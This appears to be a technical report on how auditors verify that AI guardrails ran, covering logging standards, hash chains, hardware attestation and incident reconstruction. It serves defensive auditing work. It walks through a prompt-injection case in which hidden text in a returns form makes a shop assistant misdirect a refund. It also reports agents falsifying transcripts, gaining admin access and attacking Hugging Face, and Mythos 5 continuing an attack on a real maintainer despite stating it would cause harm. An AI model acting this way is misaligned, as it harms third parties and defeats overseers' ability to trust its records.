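Auditors distinguish design evidence, which concerns how a safeguard is supposed to work, from operating evidence, which comes from the safeguard working on real traffic. A policy document is design evidence. It can show that the company intended to scan every attachment and made someone responsible for it, which helps in assigning blame. But Jin and colleagues point out that a user of someone else's agent cannot verify that it runs the advertised guardrail, because a negligent or dishonest developer may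 skip the guardrail or use an altered version.

A test report is stronger evidence, since somebody ran the guardrail and counted the results. But it covers only one version and one set of settings on the day of the test. If the record lists the same version and settings for the disputed email, the auditor can use the report's failure rate to judge whether a miss was likely. Otherwise, the report may describe a classifier that the shop had replaced weeks earlier.

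A refusal in a transcript doesn't prove that a guardrail worked. With every guardrail switched off, the model may still have refused because of its training or an instruction in the system prompt, or the refusal may have come from a fallback model. Wang and colleagues note that even a correct final answer doesn't reveal how an agent produced it. A standard message that the software sends only after a block is somewhat better evidence, but a model that has such messages in its context can copy their wording.

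### Testing a chatbot through the developer interface

A dispute in 2024 shows why it matters how a tester reached the model. About 50 experts put common election questions to five models and rated half of the answers inaccurate. They used developer interfaces, which let other companies' software send requests to a model. The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots.

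Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, called the findings "meaningless" for a similar reason, according to Fortune (2024). That is an overstatement, since other companies build products on the same interfaces and voters may use those products. Roberts said developers should read a guide to using the data responsibly, but he wasn't sure whether the guide specifically covered elections.

A company can put a safeguard in its own app without putting it in the developer interface. According to Fortune, Alex Sanderford, Anthropic's trust and safety lead, said the company would introduce an intervention to give people accurate voting information because it didn't train its model often enough to keep up with specific elections. A measure like that can easily sit outside the model. A test of the developer interface therefore can't establish what a safeguard did on the web, and testers should report results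 separately for each way of reaching the model.

Even testing both the developer interface and the web may not settle whether the safeguards were on. Suppose a company suggests that some of its safeguards were inactive on the developer interface, and testers then get similar results on the web. This counts against the idea that missing safeguards caused most of the errors, because safeguards that were active and worked well on these questions should have made the web answers noticeably better. Either the safeguards were inactive on the web too, or they made little difference. The answers alone can't show which, and the company would have to fix different things in each case.

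The strength of the comparison depends on the number of web questions. If the chatbot got 10 of 30 wrong, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 53%. A sample that small would not reveal a modest benefit from the safeguards.

Developer interfaces commonly return an identifier with each answer. If the testers kept these identifiers, the company could look up the requests in its records and report which safeguards ran on each and what they did. It could do the same for the web conversations if the testers gave it the time and account for each one.

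A published description of the safeguards can't replace those records. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes the company's election safeguards, which is evidence of how they were designed. The post also analyzes 250,000 conversations from one week and reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app were about elections or voting. This helps show how people use the product, but not whether a safeguard ran in any of those conversations.

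### What logging tools record today

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names for the data that software records about its own work, so that tools from different companies can read it. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has several fields an auditor would want. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, and it requires an error type, such as "timeout", when an operation fails.

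In April 2026, the conventions listed eight kinds of operation, including chatting with a model, retrieving documents and running a tool, but none was a guardrail check. A guardrail that is itself a language model could therefore appear in the log as an ordinary chat. The section on streamed output, where a classifier may stop an answer halfway, was still blank.

The program calling the model usually writes these spans, so they contain only the information available to that program. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider named in a span may not be the company that supplied the model. If the shop's supplier switches models without reporting it, the shop's log will contain the wrong name.

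*Proposal*, by the contributor slovingu8688-beep, pointed out that the conventions also lacked a standard event for an action that a system evaluated and rejected, though they covered invocations, tool calls and responses well. If the shop's rule check rejects a £900 refund before the tool runs, there may be no tool span. The contributor proposed a small event to record such rejections.

The standard is still changing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI to a separate repository in June and had not made an official release from there by 21 August.

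Companies have added their own guardrail fields. A tracing library from Microsoft gives each check its own span, attached to the model or tool call that the check protects. The span can record an "allow" as well as a "deny", along with a reason and any findings. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* requires each finding to include a risk category and severity, but makes the score and policy version optional. It has no specific field for the threshold. A check that detects no problem may produce no finding, and therefore no score, unless the developer adds one.

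The sample code for Microsoft's library starts the span with the decision "allow", runs the check and then changes the decision to "deny". If the check crashed, the span might keep "allow" even though no guardrail had made that decision. The library may mark the span as failed, but an auditor who searched only for decisions would miss that. "Not evaluated" would be a safer starting value.

NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, records each guardrail's name, type and decisions, whether it stopped the request, and why. It also has fields for a mode in which the model appears to start answering while the input checks are still running. These record whether the answer or the checks finished first, which would help an auditor work out whether a check that finished late could still have stopped the reply. NVIDIA uses its own names for these fields, so a business that also used another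 company's tool would have to match up the two sets of names.

The sample log for llmshieldr has an action, a risk score, the policy's name and the rule that matched, but no timestamp, request identifier or version number. Its entry for the output check is "null", so a reader can't tell from the sample alone whether the output passed or the check never ran.

An operator using any of these tools will probably have to add some fields to the record, most often the threshold and the hashes. It should also test the log by separately switching a guardrail off, making it time out, and sending it a harmless test phrase that it is set to block. If two of these tests produce identical records, an auditor won't be able to tell those events apart from the log after a real incident either.

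### Privacy, storage and harmful text

The most complete record would include every prompt, document and reply in full. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing this content by default, because it is often sensitive and large, and privacy rules may restrict it. The default also leaves out the details of tool calls, so for the stolen refund, the log might show that the assistant used the refund tool but not which account received the money.

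Guardrail records take up little storage. If each record is half a kilobyte and the shop makes three checks on each of 2,000 emails a day, a year of records takes up about 1.1 gigabytes. Full text takes up much more, especially for agents, because the software sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step. If an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final conversation is 40,000 tokens long, but logging the full input at every step would store 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 420,000 tokens. The operator can avoid most of this repetition by storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash.

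Privacy is a harder problem because customers write to the shop about their addresses, bank accounts and sometimes their health, and employees or thieves could read the logs. It helps to remove personal details before storage, as llmshieldr's sample does by replacing an email address with "[REDACTED]". But in a refund case the account number is both personal data and the most important evidence. The shop also has to calculate the hash before it removes anything, or the hash won't match the text the classifier received.

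Hashes give only partial privacy. If a message contains only a six-digit order number, someone with the log can hash each of the million possible numbers until one matches. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this, as long as the key isn't stored with the log.

A log of attacks is itself dangerous. It may contain working jailbreaks and the harmful answers they produced, and the scores would help an attacker refine new jailbreaks. It also preserves planted instructions. If the shop later asks an AI agent to search its logs for fraud, the agent will read the seller's planted instructions too.

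For production systems that handle a lot of data or sensitive text, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it in the span. The shop could then let its engineers see scores and errors but let only a few investigators open the customers' messages. It could also delete the messages sooner than the records, as far as the law allows.

The shop would do better to keep all message content for a short period, and longer when someone complains or an investigator asks, than to keep only the messages that its guardrails flag. Keeping only flagged messages would greatly reduce the amount of private text in storage, but it would also delete every attack that the guardrails missed, which an auditor most needs to read. The period has to allow for slow complaints. A customer waiting for a refund may not write again for ten days, so deleting everything after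 a week would often destroy the evidence.

The hash may still be useful after the shop has deleted the form, because the customer probably has a copy of the email. An auditor can extract the attachment's text with the same tool and hash it. If the hashes match, the classifier received that text, including the hidden paragraph. A clean form that the seller claims is the original will have a different hash. The comparison works only if nobody could have changed the hash in the shop's record.

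## How signatures and secure hardware make the record trustworthy

The shop keeps the log of what its guardrails did, even though it may be the party at fault. After a complaint, an employee could change an entry, and an auditor would see only the new version. Agent software rarely offers much protection against this. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it.

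### How a hash chain exposes a change

Suppose the shop rents its injection classifier from a supplier. The classifier times out on the vase seller's form, the shop's software fails open, and a stranger gets £180. The shop chose the fail-open setting, so it has a motive to replace "timeout" in the log with a score of 0.62 to make the failure look like an ordinary miss by the supplier's classifier.

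A hash chain makes such a change detectable. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = Hash(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

The hashes in this table are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Original contents | Original hash | Hash after the change to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request 51077, score 0.05, allow | 3e1a | 3e1a |
| 2 | Request 51078, timeout, allow | 8b44 | c907 |
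| 3 | Request 51079, score 0.11, allow | 5d2f | 16e8 |

The third entry's hash changes even though the entry's contents don't, because that hash depends on the second entry's hash. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find that the stored hashes stop matching at the second entry. The shop can still delete customers' messages on schedule, as long as the chained entries contain only hashes of those messages. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that clears its stored content in a similar way without breaking the chain.

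But the shop could change the second entry, recalculate every later hash and present a consistent chain ending in 16e8. Signing the entries wouldn't prevent this, because a digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed a particular text, and the shop can sign the new chain with its own key. To detect the change, the auditor needs the original final hash, 5d2f, from someone the shop doesn't control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the more general point that if the operator runs an append-only log, an auditor still has to trust the operator.

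### Outside timestamps and public logs

A timestamping service can supply that outside evidence. The shop sends it only the latest hash, so the service never receives customer data, and the service returns a signed statement that the hash existed at that time. If the shop changes an entry a week later, it can't get the new chain timestamped with the old date. It can still change an entry until a timestamp covers it, so more frequent timestamps give better protection. Even one a day would help with the stolen refund, because customers usually complain days later.

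A dishonest shop might timestamp two different chains and later show whichever one suits it. A public append-only log makes this harder because all readers should see the same history and can compare what they see. The main precedent is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. According to *Right to History* (2026), the system protects billions of certificates.

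These logs use a Merkle tree. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. To show that a record is in the tree, the shop supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and anyone can recalculate the root. The shop makes about 6,000 guardrail checks a day, so a proof for one record in a day's tree would need at most 13 hashes. A customer could check their own record without seeing anyone else's.

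In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, released SCITT, a general design for such logs. In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) describe how an organisation signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. They warn that registration proves only who made a statement, not that it is true. An organisation can also register some statements and withhold others.

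### Events that nobody logged

A hash chain can only protect the entries that reach it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, states that completeness is not one of its goals. Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding a hash chain to aider, a program that runs a coding agent, and making aider falsify its log as it worked. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, including 14 in which aider left out a reply from the model and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never written.

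Software can leave things out of a log unintentionally, too. SWE-agent, another coding tool, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs were missing rejected replies, mostly or entirely for this kind of reason, and nothing in the logs showed that they were incomplete.

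*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains why a stronger seal can't solve this. If the shop skipped scanning one attachment in March and logged nothing about it, its log could be the same as if it had scanned them all. An auditor who reads only that log therefore can't establish that the shop scanned every attachment. Refuting the claim is much easier, because one genuine entry for a skipped scan is enough.

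Sequence numbers help if the software assigns one to each email on arrival, before any check runs. Deleting a record then leaves a gap in the numbers. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes a similar safeguard. The system records an attempt before it evaluates a request, and then records exactly one outcome, so that:

attempts = refusals + generated answers + errors

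If a log has 2,000 attempts and 1,999 outcomes, one request is still in progress or its outcome is missing. But if the shop removes both an attempt and its outcome, the totals still match. An auditor can detect the removal only if the shop had already committed to the full set of records, for example by registering them in an outside log. An email that arrives by an unlogged route never gets a number or an attempt record.

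The shop could also send every customer a signed receipt with the email's number, time and hash. If that number were later missing from the log, the customer could prove the omission with the shop's own signature. This works only if customers keep their receipts and someone checks them. Receipts are much better at exposing repeated deletions than a single one. If each receipt had an independent 5% chance of reaching an auditor, the shop would have a 5% chance of getting caught after deleting one record and about 92% after deleting 50.

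Another solution is to have someone else write a second record. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the party that receives an agent's action should sign a receipt for it. For a refund, that party could be the payment company, which has its own reasons to keep track of the £180.

Dai and colleagues tested a second record of what passed between the agent software and the model, and of what the software did on the computer. They compared this record with the software's own log, using rules fixed in advance, and detected 64 of 66 alterations. Among 84 unaltered logs, the comparison flagged only those in which SWE-agent had dropped something. The model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls matched the second record exactly. An auditor could ask the shop's model supplier for similar copies, which would show what the model received but not whether the shop's own software had checked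 it first.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Even a complete log may contain a false verdict. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) points out that a signature doesn't prove the code behind a decision ran correctly. Secure hardware can provide better evidence through a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including software the owner controls. A TEE can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code ran and on what data.

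Jin and colleagues used this in Proof-of-Guardrail, which lets a user check that a developer's agent ran the guardrail it advertises. It works as follows:

1. The developer puts a public guardrail inside a public wrapper program. All the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls have to pass through the wrapper.
2. The TEE loads the wrapper and calculates a hash of its code, called m.
3. The developer loads the agent, including its private system prompt. The agent isn't part of m, so the developer can keep it secret.
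4. A user sends an input, x. The wrapper runs the agent with the guardrail, produces a response, r, and calculates d = Hash(x, r).
5. The hardware signs a document containing m and d, using a key that the developer can't reach.
6. The user checks the signature, calculates m from the public code, calculates d from their own copies of the input and response, and compares the results.

The user needs both values because a match on m shows that the hardware loaded the right wrapper, and a match on d shows that the attestation belongs to this exchange. The user still has to infer that the guardrail ran, since the hardware doesn't check this. The inference rests on the wrapper's public code, which should have no way to produce an attested response without running the guardrail.

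Jin and colleagues tested whether users could detect tampering. Verification detected it in all 10 trials in which they changed the guardrail's code, all 100 in which they changed the attestation and all 100 in which they changed the response. These tests show that the checks work as designed, but they covered only simple alterations, not attempts by skilled attackers to find a flaw in the wrapper or the hardware.

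The guardrail and the agent took 25% to 38% longer to run in the TEE than on an ordinary server. Each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and verifying one took about 5 milliseconds. The TEE machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server at $0.0104. The difference was mainly because the whole guardrail program had to fit in the TEE's memory. Over a 30-day month, the TEE machine would cost about $138 instead of $7.50, which many businesses could easily afford.

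The overhead was low partly because no language model ran inside the TEE. The wrapper used outside services to run GPT-5.1, which handled the agent's requests, and Llama Guard 3, which checked content safety. The attestation could therefore prove that the wrapper had requested a Llama Guard check, but users still had to trust the outside service to run the right model.

The demonstration bot also left the input out of d, so its attestations covered only the response. A user could prove that the bot answered "No" but not which question it was answering. For a disputed refund, the auditor would need the commitment to cover both the customer's email and the seller's form.

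If a reply has a full attestation, an auditor can establish most of the shop's claim that its guardrail was active: which version ran, on what text, and that the customer received the reply that was checked. But the shop could still send other replies by a route with no guardrail or attestation, so customers would have to expect an attestation with every reply and treat a missing one as a warning.

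### Why proof of execution is not proof of safety

Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the maker of the hardware, which in Jin and colleagues' tests was Amazon Web Services. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one attestation technology, this means trusting that the chips have no back doors, that AMD keeps its root keys safe, and that its firmware has no exploitable flaws. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) suggest running the same procedure on hardware from several makers so that people can choose whose attestation to trust. This makes a forgery less convincing but adds places from which confidential data could leak.

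Users also have to trust whoever has physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from TEEs through a device attached to the computer's memory. An attacker who obtained the signing key could forge attestations. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that machines in guarded data centres are better protected because these attacks require physical access. An auditor should therefore be more cautious about an attestation from a machine in the shop's own back office, where the party under suspicion has physical access.

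The wrapper can also have flaws. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run arbitrary commands inside the TEE might bypass the guardrail. They suggest letting developers load only prompts and other non-executable material, which would reduce this risk but limit what developers could add privately.

A dishonest operator can also attack its own guardrail. Proof-of-Guardrail requires the guardrail's code to be public, so the operator can study it and write a private system prompt that produces misleading answers the guardrail will pass. The user would then receive those answers with a valid attestation.

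Even when the operator is honest, proof that a guardrail ran does not show that a message was safe, because guardrails make mistakes. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in this study, and every message it missed could have carried a valid proof. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety. It does identify the exact guardrail, so an auditor knows which red-team results apply.

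### Attested tests and mathematical proofs

Schnabl and colleagues use attestation to connect a test result to the model a customer later uses. The model and the test run inside a TEE, which signs the score together with hashes of the model, the test code and the data. The signed score goes into a public log. When a customer sends a prompt, another attestation shows that the reply came from the model with that score. This would prevent a company from testing one model and deploying another, but the score could still be a poor guide to how the model behaves under attack.

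Their prototype ran a small version of Llama 3.1 entirely inside a TEE without a graphics processor. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. Much of the difference came from the slower hardware, and the researchers expect a production version with suitable graphics processors to cost as little as five times the ordinary price.

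Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware. The company first publishes a commitment to a model, which is a short value that fixes the model's weights (the numbers set in training) without listing them. It then proves mathematically that the committed model produced a given reply. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns nothing about the weights. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that would have needed about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model.

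Proving inference has since become much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November to check that a routing service or an attacker hasn't substituted another model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that it costs 70 to 95 times as much as running the model without a proof. The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system that takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model without a proof. It can prove a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model for about 6.4 cents.

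According to Solberg, who developed Sable, each FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as a complete, shorter reply. Sable's proofs cover every generated token and the decision to stop. But they are 106 to 477 mebibytes, compared with about 18.8 megabytes for FlashProve, and they aren't zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable is currently suited to models whose weights are already public.

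Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with exact integer calculations, which changes some answers. In one test, Sable's version had the same most likely token as the original model at 86.3% of positions. An operator would have to serve the integer version to customers, because a proof about it does not apply to the original.

Neither kind of proof shows that a guardrail checked the reply. A guard model such as Llama Guard is also a language model, so similar methods could in principle prove that it produced a particular verdict, but not that the verdict was correct.

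### What is in use

Cloud companies already sell TEEs, and websites rely on Certificate Transparency, but the use of these tools for guardrail records is at a much earlier stage.

| Method | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| SCITT | An IETF standard, written mainly for software supply chains |
| Signed refusal records | Individual drafts submitted to the IETF |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | Public code and a demonstration bot on Telegram |
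| Attestable Audits | Research prototype |
| FlashProve and Sable | Public code for research systems |

Kamimura's draft covers signed refusal records and responds to a January 2026 incident in which, by Kamimura's account, Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider claimed that moderation was working. Outsiders had no way to check that claim. Kamimura knows of no implementation by anyone else and reports that no regulator, court or auditor has accepted an evidence file in this format. *Refusal Transparency* (2026) proposes signed records of actions that agent systems refused. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, would have an independent custodian run the log of an agent's actions so that the operator does not keep its own evidence.

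Without waiting for any of these, the shop could start sending its latest hash to a timestamping service every hour and regularly comparing its refund log with the payment company's records. The timestamps would expose later changes to the log, and the comparison would reveal refunds that the shop had never logged.

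## How auditors reconstruct an incident

To find out why a guardrail failed, an auditor starts with the harm and works back through the records to its causes. There is often more than one, and an auditor who stops at the first may leave the others in place. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt their method from aviation and other industries where accidents kill people. They look for causes in the system's design, the conditions it ran under, and how the agent handled what it read.

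Suppose the online shop has added a destination check to its assistant. Before a refund goes out, the check looks up the card used for the order and rejects any other destination. A customer then forwards the vase seller's returns form, with its hidden instructions, and the assistant sends £180 to the seller's account anyway. Twelve days later the customer asks where the money is, and the shop calls in an auditor.

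### Preserving the evidence

The auditor first asks the shop to stop deleting records. The shop normally erases message text after 14 days, so the email and the form would be erased in two days. The auditor copies them, along with that week's logs, to storage that the shop's staff can't change, and asks the payment company and the model's supplier to keep their records too. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its policies. Nothing flagged the refund email, so under a policy like that the supplier would keep it for 30 days. Some approved customers have agreements under which the supplier stores nothing. If the shop has such an agreement, it may hold the only copy.

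Evidence can also change while a system keeps running. When AISI noticed strange traffic leaving one of its tests in July 2026, it ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. A copy made later is harder to trust because the agents may have changed the original. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns another incident that month, in which agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, relied partly on a copy of the agents' message board that OpenAI made on 20 July, but the agents had gained administrator access to the system behind the board by 19 July. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages, but could not rule it out. It also estimated that over 7% of the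 agents' transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, so an auditor should compare an agent's log with one that the agent can't access.

### Timeline, versions and matching records

The auditor next puts the shop's records in order.

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Email log | Request 60412 arrives with one attachment |
| 09:14:04 | Guardrail record | Attachment text: score 0.31, threshold 0.50, verdict "allow", no error |
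| 09:14:09 | Model log | The assistant requests a £180 refund to an account ending 7731 |
| 09:14:09 | Guardrail record | Refund limit: £180 is below £200, verdict "allow" |
| 09:14:11 | Guardrail record | Destination check: error "timeout", action "allow" |
| 09:14:12 | Payment company | £180 leaves for the account ending 7731 |
| 09:14:16 | Email log | The customer receives a reply promising the refund |

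Clocks on different companies' machines rarely match. If the payment company's raw entry showed 09:13:58, the money would seem to have left before the email arrived. The auditor can compare the two clocks on other refunds from that morning, find a steady difference of 14 seconds and correct for it. METR had a worse problem because OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

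The auditor then establishes which versions were in use. The guardrail record lists the classifier's version and settings, and the shop's settings history shows that the threshold had been 0.50 since September, so nobody had loosened it that morning. The auditor also needs the exact model, the system prompt and the code around them. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep a change log for each model version, covering its training and the surrounding software, so an investigator can check whether a recent update introduced the problem.

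The request number connects the email, the classifier's verdict and the model's output. The payment company uses its own reference numbers, so the refund tool's log has to contain both the request number and the payment reference. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that an investigator needs to know the identity used for each tool call, which helps distinguish an agent with excessive permissions from one that got around its access controls. Here the refund tool ran under the assistant's account, so it is unlikely that an employee entered the destination.

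Auditors should also check how complete the logs are. METR picked 100 messages from the agents' board at random and looked in its transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that gaps within transcripts reduced its coverage to a bit over 90%. The shop's auditor could similarly take 100 payments from the payment company's records and look for each in the shop's logs.

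### Finding the text that caused the payment

The auditor can see the hidden paragraph in the saved text, but its presence doesn't prove that it caused the payment.

*TracLLM* (2025), a study of how to trace a model's output to passages in a long prompt, describes two simple methods. In leave-one-out, the investigator removes one passage at a time and measures how far the probability of the same output falls:

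contribution of a passage = P(output given all the text) − P(output given all the text except that passage)

Applied to the request to pay the account ending 7731, the results might look like this:

| Passage removed | Probability of the same request |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Customer's complaint | 0.33 |
| Visible text of the form | 0.38 |
| Hidden paragraph | Below 0.001 |

Leave-one-out fails if the seller repeats the instruction in the small print, because removing either copy leaves the other and so neither seems to matter much. The other method gives the model each passage alone, which would expose both copies. But like MELON, it can miss text that works only together with the customer's request, such as the false claim about reimbursement.

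*AttnTrace* (2025) tested a more elaborate tracing method on a healthcare agent with three malicious texts planted in its memory. The agent retrieved 50 texts for each task. The paper reports high precision, meaning that the method wrongly flagged few texts, and high recall, meaning that it missed few planted ones. The planted texts contained optimised triggers, so the result may not apply to a paragraph of ordinary English in a returns form.

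These methods rank passages by influence, so some passage will rank first even when nothing is wrong. *PIShield* (2025) notes that an investigator must therefore first establish that malicious text influenced the output. In the shop's case, the customer's complaint and the payment to the wrong account give the investigator reason to suspect that it did.

Reading the transcript for a plausible explanation is an unreliable way to establish what caused an action. The customer did ask for a refund, and the form looks official, so the payment could seem reasonable. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defence that classifies each tool call by whether the user's request or something the agent read caused it, and warns that attackers can easily manipulate judgements based on plausibility. There is also no good evidence on how accurately anyone can reconstruct a whole incident. Wang and colleagues found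 no benchmark in their catalogue that covers the complete chain from sources to actions, so the published accuracy figures apply only to parts of it.

### Replay and its limits

In a replay, the auditor runs the recorded conversation again with the tools disconnected, so no money moves. The classifier is the easier part to replay because it should return a score of 0.31 again if given the same text, version and settings. A very different score would suggest that the record or the saved text is wrong.

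The model is harder to replay because it chooses its words partly at random. Suppose the auditor runs the conversation 25 times and the assistant produces a request to pay the seller in 9 of them. A single replay would probably have ended without a request, and a careless investigator might have concluded that the form was harmless. The auditor then deletes the hidden paragraph, runs the conversation another 25 times, and gets no payment requests. If the paragraph made no difference, all nine requests would fall in the first group only about once in 1,200 experiments. The auditor can be confident that the paragraph mattered, but can't rule out a request without it, since none in 25 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%.

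Auditors sometimes cannot run the model involved in an incident. METR could not query the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and restricted access after the incident. Running a successor may help in deciding on repairs, but it gives weaker evidence about the original event.

An attacker can remove planted text from a web page after the attack succeeds, so the auditor needs the copy that the agent read. The auditor also needs the rest of the agent's context, which may have included a saved note about the seller in its memory or an order record that staff have since corrected. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping basket, from before, during and after the agent's use of it.

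UK AISI's study of its July incident shows how investigators can work around some of these problems. During a test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. UK AISI announced the follow-up in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

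On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary so that it fits in the context. The investigators produced such a summary from just before a key event, changed what it said about the maintainer, and let the model continue. The replay couldn't use the original websites, so a simulator with no internet access generated the tools' replies, based on the original transcripts. The team ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no added clarifications to 16. They changed only this information, so they could measure how much it affected the model's behaviour.

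The replay was closer to a controlled experiment than to a recording of the incident. The investigators had replaced misleading words in the original summary, such as "persona" for a real person, so even the version with no added clarifications differed from what the model had received in July. Some models showed signs of suspecting a simulation, and the team excluded one, GPT-6 Astra, from the main replay analysis for that reason. The samples were also small. In one version, the model continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples, which is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 31%.

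### Asking the model for its reasons

If the auditor asked the assistant why it paid the seller, the assistant would probably give a fluent answer. But it would generate that answer from the text in its context, because it has no separate record of the computation behind the payment. If the form is still in the context, the hidden paragraph could influence the explanation too.

AISI's replay is direct evidence of the problem. With all 16 clarifications in the summary, Mythos 5 generally answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When the investigators let it resume the task from the same summary, it continued the attack in all 25 samples. An investigator who had only the answers would have expected it to stop. For some other models, the mismatch between answers and behaviour nearly disappeared when the investigators asked whether the maintainer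 was real instead of whether a real person would come to harm.

Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is more useful because it is part of the original event. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without it, although they list their dependence on it as a limitation. Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced an action. If the assistant had written "the form gives the account for refunds", the auditor should treat that as a lead and test it by removing the paragraph.

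### Findings and repairs

Before reaching a conclusion, the auditor checks other explanations for the payment. The customer might have asked for a different account, but the email contains no account number. The classifier might have received only part of the form, but the text it checked has the same hash as the text the model received, and the saved text with that hash includes the hidden paragraph. Someone might have redirected the payment after it left the shop, but the payment company's record has the same destination as the model's request.

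The auditor can then state each finding separately, with its own level of confidence.

| Finding | Main evidence | Confidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden paragraph led the assistant to choose the seller's account | Saved form, model log, replays with and without the paragraph | High | Remove invisible text before the model reads a file |
| The attachment classifier ran and missed the attack | Score of 0.31 against a threshold of 0.50, no error, matching hashes | Very high | Retrain the classifier on instructions of this kind |
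| The destination check timed out and failed open | Error "timeout" followed by action "allow", then the payment | Very high | Hold the refund for a member of staff when the check fails |
| The seller wrote the hidden paragraph | The form's origin and the account's owner | Moderate | Obtain the form from other customers before acting against the seller |

The last finding is weaker because the customer could have edited the form, perhaps with the seller's help. If another customer's copy had the same paragraph, such an edit would be much less likely.

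Either guardrail could have prevented the loss. The auditor can rerun the destination check on the same request, and it rejects the payment because the account doesn't match the order. The shop should probably repair this check first, since it doesn't depend on how an attacker words an instruction. Retraining the classifier helps mainly with forms like this one, but it also protects actions that have no destination to check.

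The shop could lower the classifier's threshold to 0.30, which would have caught the form but would also block more harmless attachments. Auditors can estimate how many from the records of passed checks. If the shop receives 400 attachments a day and 3% of the harmless ones score between 0.30 and 0.50, the change would block about 12 more harmless attachments daily. The same records might show that the destination check timed out on only 6 of last month's 9,000 refunds, so holding those for staff would take very little work.

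If the shop had logged only blocks, the log would have no entry for either failed guardrail, and replay could not recover the missing information. Running the classifier again would still give 0.31, but this would prove only that it would have missed the form if it had run. Retrying the destination check would be more misleading, because the check would work, making it look as if someone had switched it off that morning. The shop might then discipline an engineer for a failure caused by a slow server.

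### Looking for incidents that nobody has reported

Most customers whose refund went missing would complain, but someone whose data leaked might never know, so auditors have to search for leaks without a complaint to start from.

A random sample often misses rare events. If 6 of the shop's 60,000 monthly emails led to stolen refunds, an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have about a 10% chance of finding any of the six. Software that compared the destination of every refund with the order records would find all six, but it would miss attacks that steal something else. The auditor should combine automatic searches for known signs of trouble, including timeouts and scores just below a threshold, with a smaller random sample that might reveal something unexpected.

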